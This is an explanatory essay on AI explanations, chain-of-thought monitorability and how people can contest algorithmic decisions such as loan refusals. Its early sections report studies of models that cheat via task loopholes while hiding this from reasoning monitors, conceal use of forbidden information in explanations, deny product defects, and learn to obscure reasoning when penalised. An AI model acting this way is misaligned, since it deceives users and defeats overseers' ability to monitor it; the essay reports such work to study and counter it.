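Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, studied a model's explanations of its own answers. They gave an eight-billion-parameter model mathematics problems and a "math book" containing the solutions, which it was told not to use. In another task, the model had to choose a male or female pronoun for a sentence that mentioned a profession, without relying on stereotypes about that profession.

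The researchers compared the model's answers with and without the forbidden information. In one test, having the solution raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points, but the share of explanations that mentioned using it rose by only 1.6 points. So even before any extra training, the model often used the solutions but gave explanations that didn't mention them.

The reward model made this worse because its only inputs were the prompt and the response. It gave correct answers high scores but lowered them if the explanation disclosed use of the book. When the researchers kept the highest-scoring of 16 responses, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that disclosed use of the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

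Not all of that gain came from the book, because accuracy also rose when the solution was absent. The advantage from having the solution shrank slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 points. The pronoun task provides clearer evidence that selection increased reliance on forbidden information. The effect of the profession on stereotypical answers grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while the share of explanations that acknowledged it rose from 23.3% to 30.3%. Training on the reward model's preferences, rather than just selecting responses, produced similar results in seven of eight comparisons.

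Ferreira and colleagues then, in effect, built a removal test into the reward. They ran each question again without the forbidden information and told the reward model whether the answer had changed. This reduced the tendency to produce misleading explanations.

A bank could use the same method to check whether religion or a postcode had changed a recommendation. But it would have to choose the factors in advance and run the model at least twice for each case. Like any faithfulness test, the method would also miss errors in the file.

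### Direct and indirect pressure on reasoning

Training can put direct or indirect pressure on a chain of thought. The pressure is direct when the reward depends on the content of the reasoning, for example when a grader reads it and marks down suspicious passages. It is indirect when the reward depends on something else, such as the final output or length, but training still changes the reasoning. The same model writes the reasoning and the final output, so habits it learns for one can spread to the other.

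If a developer rewards a model when a monitor finds nothing wrong, the monitor replaces the loan officer in the approval formula. A model can win more approval by misbehaving less or by writing reasoning that the monitor accepts. Earlier work at OpenAI found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide its intent while continuing to cheat, according to *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026).

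Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, compared ways of rewarding a model on three programming and mathematics tasks. Each task had a loophole that let the model earn the reward without doing the work. When the researchers rewarded only success on the task, a monitor that read the model's reasoning became much less accurate on two of the tasks, even though the reward did not depend on the reasoning. When they also rewarded the monitor's approval, its accuracy fell further on all three.

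On the programming task, cheating became less common early in this training and then returned. A possible explanation follows from the formula. While a monitor can tell good behaviour from bad, h − f is large and behaving well reliably wins approval. As f rises, the incentive to behave well weakens. Because of the early improvement, developers could mistake a short trial of such a reward for a success.

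Text about monitoring can make a model's reasoning less revealing, even when no reward has ever depended on that reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a later paper by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), reproduced this effect in a model that had learned from invented documents that a monitor would read its reasoning and that the model might be shut down for what it wrote there.

### Reasoning that graders saw by accident

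Many developers try not to grade reasoning text, but in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had done so by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines OpenAI's account. Redwood read an early draft of that account, and OpenAI added information in response to Redwood's questions.

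The graders were language models that scored transcripts during reinforcement learning. They could see the chain of thought in 1.5% of the training runs, or "trajectories", for GPT-5.4 Thinking. At Anthropic, the exposure affected 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. These percentages measure how often a grader could see the reasoning, not how often the reasoning changed a score, so they are a poor basis for ranking the two companies' models by how much harm the mistake did.

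OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. Its graders gave similar scores whether or not they saw the reasoning, and the models' scores on Guan and colleagues' monitorability measure stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, with no effect on the monitorability score, but did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In further experiments, it deliberately graded reasoning and looked for changes, and all but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models.

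Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The reviewer says the evidence removes about 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare but important statements. Suppose that in one affected trajectory in 1,000, the model mentioned a goal its developers would not want it to have, and the grader lowered its score for that. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore its average monitorability score, stayed the same. The reviewer considers this unlikely, at perhaps 3%.

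In that scenario, the grader would penalise 1.5% × 0.1% of all trajectories, or 15 in a million. The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake. It argues that commercial training may be so extensive that even this fraction exceeds the amount used in most published experiments. The correct figure weakens that argument somewhat, but outsiders can't tell whether it holds because OpenAI does not disclose how much training it does.

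The review also says the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively. It warns against focusing only on accidental grading, because ordinary training on outputs and training new models on older models' text could affect the reasoning more.

### Training for monitorability

If training can make reasoning less informative, it may also be able to make it more so. Both papers by Anwar and colleagues reward a model when its reasoning is closely tied to its output. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The researchers then calculate how probable a given output is after its own reasoning and after each of the other texts. Leaving out an adjustment for length, the reward is

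log(probability after its own reasoning ÷ average probability after all the sampled reasoning texts)

Suppose a bank's model writes four chains of thought about an applicant, one of which leads to a refusal. If that refusal has a probability of 0.8 after the chain that led to it and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others, the average is 0.3 and the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If the refusal is equally probable after all four chains, the reward is log(1) = 0, because the reasoning made no difference to the output.

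In the earlier experiments, adding this reward largely preserved the monitor's accuracy, even when the researchers also gave a reward for winning the monitor's approval. Cheating disappeared during training on the programming task and never took hold on one of the mathematics tasks. On the third task, it became less common but did not stop.

The later paper uses a version of the reward in a separate training stage to repair existing damage. One test started with a model that usually cheated on programming tasks and almost never revealed it in its reasoning. The repair stage reduced the rate of cheating from 86.3% to 26.6%. The monitor still missed most of the remaining cases, but it caught 37.4% of them, up from 1.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%.

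The same method also helped with a customer service model that denied product defects. When a product had a defect, the share of responses that denied it fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the share of those denials that the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. On three safety benchmarks, monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses from models that had not been deliberately damaged.

Anwar and colleagues worked with models they had deliberately damaged, and they note that the results may not extend to problems that arise naturally in stronger systems. It is also unknown whether the gains would survive further training. Reasoning can also predict an output without giving a good reason for it. For example, reasoning that leads firmly from someone else's missed payment to refusing an applicant would earn a high reward.

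### Pressure to be brief

Developers also train models to write shorter reasoning because long reasoning is slow and expensive. Shorter reasoning might leave out what an overseer needs. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this in 15 settings, using three models and three training methods.

The first test was whether someone reading the reasoning could still tell that something had influenced an answer. For hints about a user's opinions, they could. Even when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter, no model's monitorability, scored from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.08. For misleading cues in medical questions, most models lost 0.1 or less, but the strictest length limit reduced the score by more than 0.2 on all three. The loss depended more on how much shorter the reasoning had become than on its final length.

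In 11 of the 15 settings, the reasoning became significantly less useful for predicting the model's answers to related cases. This was mostly because the models more often gave different answers when asked the same question again. One model had based its diabetes predictions almost entirely on glucose levels. After training, its reasoning still emphasised glucose, but its answers no longer followed glucose levels as reliably.

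Such a change matters more to an applicant than to a monitor that checks for forbidden influences, because the applicant has less reason to expect a different decision after she fixes the problem named in the explanation. But shorter reasoning does not always have this effect. One method cut a model's reasoning by 65% and made it slightly more useful for prediction.

The later paper by Anwar and colleagues also found that some of the monitorability lost to brevity can be recovered. On a set of difficult science questions, their repair stage restored 56.3% of what a large model had lost, while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. However, the model's monitorability had fallen only slightly, from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale.

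### When approval is a safe target

If reviewers accepted every right recommendation and no wrong ones, a model could win more approval only by being right more often. Optimising for approval is therefore fairly safe when reviewers, whether people or programs, can reliably check the result. It becomes dangerous when they have to judge by how the text sounds, because the model can then win more approval by changing the text without improving its recommendations.

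A developer can't settle this by testing reviewers before training, and needs to measure f again on the trained model's outputs. On questions that both versions of the model got wrong in Wen and colleagues' experiment, f rose because the outputs had changed, not because the reviewers had become less competent.

The risk to reasoning text depends on what training rewards. Rewarding a monitor's approval produced the worst results in these experiments. Rewarding only the output avoids direct pressure on the reasoning but can still make it less informative, while moderate pressure to be brief often does little harm to monitoring. A reward that ties reasoning to outputs can offset some of the damage. The cases where reasoning was accidentally graded suggest that a small amount of grading can have no visible effect on average, but they provide little evidence about its effect on rare statements.

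Penalties for false acceptance help only if the developer has a reliable record of which decisions were wrong. Suppose the bank trains its explanations on past cases and sets c at 4. If it checks past refusals by applying its formula to the files, it will record its refusal of the applicant as right, because her file scores 0.74. The officer's approval will then count as a success, and training will favour the explanation that produced it. To count the approval as an error, the bank would need information from outside the file, such as the applicant's own payment records or the result of a successful appeal.

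## What a person needs in order to overturn a decision

To win an appeal, a person needs a standard of correctness that the institution accepts. Freiesleben and colleagues take that standard from the institution's own aims. A bank, for example, wants to lend to people who will repay, and it has decided how much risk to accept. An applicant can challenge a refusal by showing that it conflicts with those aims, without having to change the bank's mind about what is fair.

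### Three decisions about one applicant

Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if she wouldn't. Let x be the true facts about her that the model considers, and x̃ the same facts as the file records them. The true probability that someone with those facts repays is p(x), the model's estimate is p̂, and the bank's threshold is τ. With 1 for lending and 0 for refusing, Freiesleben and colleagues define three decisions:

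normatively correct decision: d* = y

epistemically correct decision: d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0

actual decision: d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0

The normatively correct decision is the one the bank would make if it could see the future. Since it can't, the best it can do is the epistemically correct decision, which follows from the true facts and the risk it has accepted. The actual decision can differ from that because the model is wrong, the file is wrong, or both.

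Suppose the bank's score is its estimate of the probability of repayment. The applicant's file gives 0.74, below the threshold of 0.80, so the actual decision is to refuse. If the formula is accurate, her true record gives 0.83, and the epistemically correct decision is to lend. Nobody knows the normatively correct decision, because 17 in 100 people like her would default. Likewise, most people whom the bank correctly refuses at 0.74 would have repaid.

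Freiesleben and colleagues then distinguish four levels at which someone can challenge a decision, from the strongest grounds to the weakest.

| Level | What is wrong | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges what the person did or will do | Evidence that the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what the person's true features warrant | A wrong entry, or disagreement among equally good models |
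| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about someone with similar features | A counterfactual or an Anchor, combined with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for someone with similar features | LIME, combined with a sound intuition |

Only the first two levels give grounds for reversing a decision. If the file is correct, epistemic contestability implies the two levels below it, so a person could start an appeal by looking for errors in similar cases. But that search may find nothing if the file is wrong, because the model may be accurate.

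### Why an error nearby is not enough

To show what explanations can't prove, Freiesleben and colleagues use a toy example with one feature, x, between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment equals x and the threshold is 0.5, so a lender should accept everyone with x above 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − 2x after that, so it accepts people with x between 0.25 and 0.75.

Someone at 0.20 is refused and learns from a counterfactual explanation that 0.26 would have been enough. She objects that two such similar people should get the same decision. She is right in this case, but the wrong decision is the acceptance at 0.26, and a lender who corrected it would still refuse her. Her intuition isn't always sound, because any threshold separates people who are nearly identical. The bank's threshold, for example, separates someone with two missed payments who earns 38,000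 euros from someone with the same record who earns one euro more.

LIME provides weaker evidence. For a person at 0.60, it reports that a higher x lowers the estimate, when it should raise it. The model is indeed inaccurate here, because it estimates 0.80 and the true probability is 0.60. But both numbers are above 0.5, so the decision is correct, and so is every other decision within 0.1 of this person. (This person was accepted, but a mirror image of the example gives a correct refusal.)

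Real data can produce similar conflicts. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on a German credit dataset. The tree refused an applicant's request for 1,344 in credit but would have approved a request for 1,382. A larger loan is usually harder to repay, so the refusal looks absurd, but the lender could reply that the tree should have refused both requests.

An Anchor is a rule that was enough to settle the decision, so similar people who meet it almost always get the same result. Another tree refused everyone with a low checking-account status and a loan of more than 31 months. An applicant might object that people with good savings should get loans even that long. If she is right, the model is wrong to refuse people who meet its rule but have good savings, though she may not be one of them.

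Her case is stronger than this framework suggests if her rule is correct and covers her. If everyone with good savings deserves a loan and she has good savings, the refusal must be wrong. She can show the error by pointing to the refusal itself, so she doesn't need the Anchor.

These arguments are about what an explanation proves, but a person can begin an appeal without proving that the decision was wrong. Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They distinguish a triggering standard, which must be met to start a review, from an overturn standard, which must be met to reverse the decision, and they adopt the triggering standard. The strange result about the larger loan might well justify a review, even though it doesn't show that the refusal was wrong.

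### A wrong entry in the file

The applicant's best evidence is the missed payment that was wrongly attributed to her. If she proves that it was a stranger's, the decision changes. Freiesleben and colleagues assume here that the model is correct. That is a strong assumption, but a bank can hardly reject it while using the same model for everyone else.

She has to see the entry, prove that it is wrong and find out whether correcting it would change the decision. If she earned 28,000 euros, the same correction would raise her score only from 0.70 to 0.79, and the bank would still refuse. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend "what-if" access, which would let people see the model's output for a limited set of inputs that they choose.

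Proof may be the hardest part of overturning a decision. A bank statement can show that a person made a payment, but it can't easily show that she never owed a stranger's debt. The creditor holds the contract and could settle the matter much faster, so it would make sense to require the bank or the creditor to document a disputed entry.

### Equally good models that disagree

Developers make many choices when they train a model, and some are arbitrary, such as the random numbers used to start the training. Different choices can lead to models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose the bank's process could just as easily have produced this formula, with the same accuracy:

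score = 0.44 + 0.015 × income in thousands of euros − 0.05 × missed payments

| | Bank's formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's file as it stands | 0.74, refuse | 0.82, lend |
| Her corrected file | 0.83, lend | 0.87, lend |
| Someone else with 22,000 euros and no missed payments | 0.82, lend | 0.77, refuse |

She would have gotten the loan under the second formula even with the stranger's missed payment in her file, so the denial depended on the bank's choice of model as well as on the error in its data.

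Freiesleben and colleagues use such disagreement to calculate a minimum chance of error. Suppose that four of ten equally good models would lend to someone and six would refuse. If lending is correct, six models are wrong, and if refusing is correct, four are wrong. A model picked at random is therefore wrong about this person with a probability of at least 40%. In general:

chance of error ≥ the smaller of the share that lend and the share that refuse

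This assumes that the file is correct and that the bank has no good reason to prefer its own model. The applicant's file contains a wrong entry, so that error is a better ground for her appeal.

There is a good argument that a bank should have to reverse a refusal when equally good models disagree, because it can't explain why someone should lose a loan that one of those models would have granted. However, the minimum, which is the smaller of the share of models that would lend and the share that would refuse, can never exceed 50%, so it can't show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. It also ignores which side the bank's model is on. If nine of ten models would lend and the bank happens to use the tenth, the minimum is only 10%, the same as for someone whom nine models would refuse, although the first person has a much better case.

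If one model's approval were enough to reverse a refusal automatically, the bank would also have to lend to anyone whom any of its models approved, and the more models it trained, the more people it would have to accept. The person in the last row of the table would keep the loan too, since nobody appeals against an approval. The bank would probably respond by raising its threshold, and so refuse loans to other applicants.

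When equally good models disagree about a loan application, the disagreement seems a better reason to review a refusal than to reverse it. But a school that accuses a student of cheating should have to prove it, and it has not done so if an equally good model would clear the student.

The reviewer should also look at how far apart the scores are. If they are all close to the threshold, the person is a borderline case, and a second review may not resolve much. If they range from very low to very high, the models have learned little about people like this one, and further evidence could decide the case. Either side could get the result it wants by choosing which models to compare, much as a bank can choose the explanation that suits it. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend drawing the comparison models at random, without regard to the person's features.

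### Evidence the model did not consider

A professor who suspects a student of cheating can look at earlier drafts, handwritten notes or the document's version history, which software that scores only the final text can't use. Freiesleben and colleagues call such information "overruling evidence" if taking it into account would change the epistemically correct decision. Suppose another applicant did miss two payments but has enough savings at a different bank to repay the whole loan. A score of 0.74 may be accurate for people with her income and payment record but too low for those who also have such savings.

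They support this with a theorem that optimal decisions based on more information are, on average, wrong no more often than those based on less. That is true for a threshold of 0.5, but not always for one of 0.80. Suppose 100 applicants each seem 85% likely to repay. The bank lends to all of them, and about 15 default. New evidence shows that 50 are 95% likely to repay and the other 50 are 75% likely, so the bank now refuses the second group. On average, 37.5 of the people refused would have repaid and 2.5 of those who get loans default, so errors rise from 15 to 40.

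The extra evidence still helps by the bank's own standard. A threshold of 0.80 makes sense if a default is four times as bad as losing a good customer. If defaults are weighted that way, the error total falls from 60 to 47.5. But applicants will submit only evidence that helps them, and a reviewer has to allow for that.

The bank also has no formula for weighing evidence such as savings elsewhere or a letter from a doctor, so the applicant has to persuade a person that the evidence improves her chances of repaying enough to reverse the decision. Some wrong decisions can't be challenged this way. Freiesleben and colleagues mention an applicant who looks certain to default but would later win the lottery.

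All three kinds of evidence cost money, because the bank would have to train extra models, answer queries and read submissions. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that an institution unable to support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision. They also argue that European data protection law already gives people rights to such evidence.

Their framework deliberately leaves out ethical objections to the bank's standards. If a postcode predicts repayment because it stands in for ethnicity, a refusal based on it could count as epistemically correct. Someone challenging that refusal needs different grounds.

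### Letting people test their own counterfactuals

The first failure Huang and Grote consider is discrimination. They discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for low-skilled service jobs with employers that screened applicants by personality test. The useful counterfactual for him is that a better test score would have got him an interview. But he would also have to show that his illness lowered his score and had little bearing on the work. He had reports from earlier jobs that could help with the second point, but another applicant with the same score might not have such reports.

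Sometimes only a combination of changes reveals discrimination. An employer that rejected a woman who isn't white might still have rejected her if she were white or if she were a man, but interviewed her if she were a white man. With n characteristics, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check, or 7 for three characteristics and 31 for five. Software that gives advice on recourse would normally leave all of these out, as it would a past missed payment, because the person can't change them.

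A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about an unusual person. In an invented example, a hospital's model predicts that a man called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and patients with this condition tend to have too much iron. The explanation "If you were not vegan, your risk would be low" reveals the faulty inference only to someone who knows about his condition and its link to iron. His diagnosis is also an example of overruling evidence.

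The remaining failures are errors in data or calculation, and for these Huang and Grote recommend showing people their records. No single counterfactual will suit everyone for the other failures, so they propose letting people test a limited number of their own. The institution could then no longer choose which counterfactual a person sees. The loan applicant could enter the facts as she knows them, 32,000 euros and one missed payment, and get 0.83. She would then know that the bank's file contained different facts, even if she had never seen it.

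*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes a more detailed version of the idea. People would have 30 days to request access and could then run up to 50 queries on the version of the model used to judge them. In Stewart's example, hiring software gives a 58-year-old woman a score of 0.42, below its threshold of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. The higher score would not automatically reverse the decision, but the employer would have to justify the difference.

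One drawback is that queries can disclose the model. The loan applicant could work out the bank's whole formula from her score of 0.74 and two queries. Removing one missed payment gives 0.83, so each missed payment lowers the score by 0.09. Adding 1,000 euros of income gives 0.75, so each extra 1,000 euros raises it by 0.01. She can then calculate the starting value of 0.60. A limit of 50 queries would not protect a formula this simple. It is more useful for a model with hundreds of features, but a thousand refused applicants working together would have 50,000 queries. Huang and Grote add that answers can leak sensitive information about other people, and that methods for preventing this also require a limit on queries.

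Another drawback is that an applicant who knows the formula may try to game it by changing what it measures. This is a small problem for the bank, because it can check payslips, and someone who really earns more is a better risk. It is a serious problem in fraud detection, where a fraudster could keep testing until something passed. Stewart would allow only licensed representatives to run queries in such fields. Huang and Grote also worry that privileged people would be better at gaming, which could increase inequality.

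Institutions could also cheat by using software that detects test queries and hides its bias, much as some carmakers' software detected emissions tests. Stewart recommends unannounced audits with unusual queries, and penalties for treating tests differently from real queries.

Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the resolved cases, challengers with some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, while those with none succeeded in 1 of 11. Four challengers received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all of them lost.

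These figures can't show that access caused the success, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers avoid cases they can't prove, and courts may grant access more readily when a case already looks strong. Stewart, who did all the coding, counted borderline cases as having partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system. A case could therefore count as having access simply because it was well prepared.

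### Reasons that cite a rule

Even if the applicant's record is correct and every model gives the same result, she might object that the bank should not consider her age, or should not count a payment she missed while she was in hospital. An explanation of what caused the refusal can't answer these objections. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) points out that "we considered your age" may explain a refusal but doesn't show that it was permissible. To show that, the bank would have to cite a rule, such as one that borrowers must be adults and must finish repaying before they retire. Citing a rule in this way justifies a particular decision, whereas Huang and Grote use "justification" for the defence of a model as a whole.

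In the loan example, the bank could write: "We lend only when we estimate the chance of repayment at more than 80%. We count a payment as missed when it is over 30 days late. Our records show missed payments on a phone contract in March and a car loan in June." An applicant who has never owned a car would know to dispute the car loan. She could also say that her phone payment was only 20 days late, or that the 30-day rule is too strict. "Refused under our responsible lending policy" also refers to a norm, but it would not tell her which facts or rules she could dispute.

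Dignum and colleagues propose turning an appeal into a formal dialogue. The bank states that it should refuse the loan, and the applicant denies this. The bank must then give a reason, such as the two missed payments. If she disputes one of them, the bank must support that claim too, for instance with the record. Whoever runs out of sufficiently strong arguments loses. The applicant would not have to prove her whole case at the start, but somebody would still have to decide which arguments are stronger.

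In 2021, Henin and Le Métayer built an interactive tool along these lines called Algocate, which generates evidence for and against a decision by reference to norms. It needs a complete logical statement of those norms and a ranking of the arguments, which Freiesleben and colleagues consider difficult in practice. For example, a rule about "reasonable" excuses for late payment is harder to write in logic than a rule about loan terms.

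*Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, a position paper by Kolářová and Schmude (2026), argues that institutions should explain the goals and values behind a whole system as well as its individual results, so that people can decide which to challenge. Its example is software meant to rate the employability of Austrian jobseekers, a plan Austria halted in 2020. One information sheet gives arguments for and against the claim that misclassification could harm people, and another lists the ethical principles the employment agency had adopted.

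A list of principles doesn't show that the agency followed them, and Kolářová and Schmude suggest adding a sheet on whether it did. They also think justifications can make unfavourable decisions easier to accept. This is welcome when the decision is right, but justifying a wrong decision may only discourage an appeal. Kolářová and Schmude did not test their designs with jobseekers.

Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that understanding why a decision is correct helps people contest it more than seeing how the algorithm works. But a reason that appeals to a respectable norm can hide the real cause of a decision. In the lending experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, concerns about debt hid the influence of religion. To appeal, a person needs to know the rule that would make the decision right and have enough evidence to check whether the institution applied it.

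### What people asked for in the Delft interviews

Few researchers have asked affected people what they would need. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had let their homes to short-term visitors, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. The researchers chose equal numbers of people with low, medium and high knowledge of AI.

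Each participant read a fictional letter from their own city. It accused them of running an illegal holiday let, warned of penalties of up to 21,750 euros and said that the city used AI to find suspected cases. The researchers modelled the system on one that Amsterdam had planned but not put into use. They also provided an information sheet with a SHAP-style list of features that had raised the risk score, starting with "street code +3.87" and "anonymous reporter yes/no +2.5".

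All 21 participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, but the list of features didn't give them what they needed. One said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed." They wanted a concrete reason with proof, and many also wanted to see the policy behind it. This is understandable, because a street code can make a rental more likely but isn't evidence that one took place. An innocent person can't rebut a street code, and it doesn't tell a guilty person which rule they broke.

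Participants' interest in the system itself varied with how much they knew about AI. Those who knew little mostly didn't care how it worked, because they couldn't see how to use that information in an appeal. Those who knew more asked about data, privacy and bias. Only people with experience in AI fairness expected to use details about the model. Participants questioned the system mainly when they imagined that they had never let the home, because it is hard to prove that something did not happen.

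They preferred a human reviewer, and many wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. They also thought it unfair to have to correct the system's mistakes. One suggested that the city contact people and discuss the reasons before sending any warning, and a few wanted compensation for time lost to a false accusation.

The interviews are good evidence about what people find missing in such a letter, but not about which information would win an appeal. None of the participants had actually received an accusation, and all had university degrees. People with less education might need even more help, and someone refused a loan might ask for different things than someone accused of breaking the law.

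### Help from advocates and unions

People can rely on experts to interpret the evidence behind a decision, as they do with legal or medical problems. Critics of a right to explanation object that most people lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to use technical explanations. This is a fair objection to handing someone a list of SHAP values, but a much less convincing reason to withhold evidence.

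Huang and Grote suggest using case workers who know the law, the field and the model. They compare a case worker to a doctor who asks a patient with headaches about recent changes in their life, because the patient knows the answers but not which ones matter. Behm might not have realised that his bipolar disorder could affect a personality test, but a case worker who knew about the disorder could suggest a query on the test score. When only a few queries are available, such advice could determine whether a person finds evidence before using them all.

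An advocate who sees many cases can also notice patterns that a person could not see from their own case alone. Stewart describes a case in which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission compared results across applicants, found that the company iTutorGroup's software filtered out older people, and obtained a $365,000 settlement from the company. Some participants in the interviews by Yurrita and colleagues similarly thought that people whom the system had wrongly flagged could look for patterns together, and that a group would have a better chance of challenging the system itself.

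A union could do something similar if an employer scores its staff, because it can compare members who do the same job. But there is little evidence on how well this works. Stewart groups union representation with experienced private lawyers, so we can't tell from the data what unions add. Also in this data, government agencies and well-funded public interest organisations had access to evidence in all 85 of their resolved cases. They may have been better at obtaining it, or may have taken on only cases where they could get it.

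Intermediaries have interests of their own. A case worker employed by the bank might hesitate to find the bank at fault, and a lawyer may turn down a claim that is worth less than the fee. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that public authorities could fund groups of affected people while leaving them independent. Confidentiality rules could let an advocate inspect a model that the bank would not show to the public, with less risk of disclosure and gaming.

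## How explanations affect the decision to appeal

Evidence and advocates can help only people who decide to appeal. People often receive the explanation in a refusal notice just as they are deciding whether to appeal. It may give them some information about whether the refusal was right. It also shows how the institution treats people, which can make even a wrong refusal easier to accept.

### Procedural justice

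Procedural justice is the fairness of how an authority reaches a decision, rather than of the result. People judge decisions partly by whether the authority heard them, respected them and gave them reasons. According to research summarised in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026), people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when they get reasons that they can understand and that signal that the authority was neutral, listened to them and respected them.

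People might value a hearing or an appeal because it can correct mistakes, or because it shows that they matter. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, cite earlier work in which a chance to speak made a decision seem fairer even when it was too late to change the decision.

They tested the two accounts with 1,919 American job seekers, who each made eight choices between two hypothetical hiring systems. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants, and the researchers varied the other features independently. A right to human re-review made people 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a system, and a "meaningful explanation" added 12.8 points. Participants also cared about errors, since cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% added 28.5 points. But they valued the right to re-review about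 as much when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it rejected 30%.

This suggests that people value appeals partly for their own sake. But the descriptions left out how well the re-review worked, and participants may have doubted that it would catch the extra mistakes.

Procedure also affects how fair people think AI judges are. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human one. Giving the parties a hearing before the AI judge, or making its decisions easier to interpret, narrowed the gap.

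An institution can give people a polite hearing and clear reasons as easily when its decision is wrong as when it is right, so explanations can raise acceptance without improving decisions.

### Three experiments on unwelcome decisions

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants got a process explanation of how the AI worked, others got an outcome explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation, according to ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*.

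On a seven-point scale, cognitive trust, meaning confidence that the process was reliable, rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Affective trust, its emotional counterpart, rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with a process explanation and to 4.33 with an outcome explanation.

The process explanation lowered people's intention to appeal almost as much as the outcome explanation did, even though it described the AI system only in general terms and contained nothing about the particular case. Such an explanation could reasonably persuade people that the court's rulings are usually right, but it would not help them recognise a wrong one. The researchers also found that feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. This fits procedural justice theory, although the estimate can't prove that feeling respected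 caused the trust.

The press release does not mention whether the experiment varied the correctness of the ruling. As described there, the experiment shows that explanations can discourage appeals, but not whether they discourage appeals against correct rulings more than appeals against incorrect ones.

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at Delft University of Technology in which 267 people saw a bank's rejection of Kim, a fictional loan applicant. Some participants also saw how much each factor had counted and which changes would have got Kim the loan. The researchers also varied whether a human checked cases in which the system had low confidence, and whether Kim could contest the result.

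Explanations made people rate the information Kim received as fairer, and a right to contest made them rate the procedure as fairer. Both effects were large. Human oversight had no detectable effect, whereas the job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study cared a great deal about human involvement. One likely reason for the difference is that humans made the final decision in that study, while the bank's employee saw only the uncertain cases.

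Being able to contest the decision raised participants' ratings of the procedure by about the same amount with and without an explanation, although an explanation ought to make the right to contest more useful. Participants also doubted that Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice at −1.84 without a right to contest, −0.81 if Kim could object and add information, and −0.65 if a new human reviewer would decide. Participants were rating somebody else's case, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone would appeal.

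A Max Planck Institute study in Germany provides the clearest evidence that a reason can be effective without informing anyone. For *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) asked 4,250 people to rate official decisions about refugee transfers, daycare places and university admission. In the daycare case, a letter tells a mother that the authority can't offer her child a place. The letter has five versions. The first gives no reason, the second says only that the authority allocates places under the "applicable regulations", and the third describes the general criteria. The last two also explain her case, one by saying that her chosen centres are full and the other by saying that she might have got a place had she considered centres further away.

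The table shows how much each kind of reason raised fairness ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with no reason, across all three subjects.

| Reason given | Automated decision | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" only | +0.30 | +0.39 |
| General criteria | +0.48 | +0.34 |
| Criteria and the cause in this case | +1.22 | +0.82 |
| Criteria and a counterfactual | +1.10 | +0.74 |

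For automated decisions, the empty reason produced about a quarter of the improvement that the causal one did. Individual reasons also cut the fairness gap between human and automated decisions by more than half. But the extra detail did not let participants verify anything, because the sentence about full centres would have been the same if the authority had overlooked a free place.

### Two readings of fewer appeals

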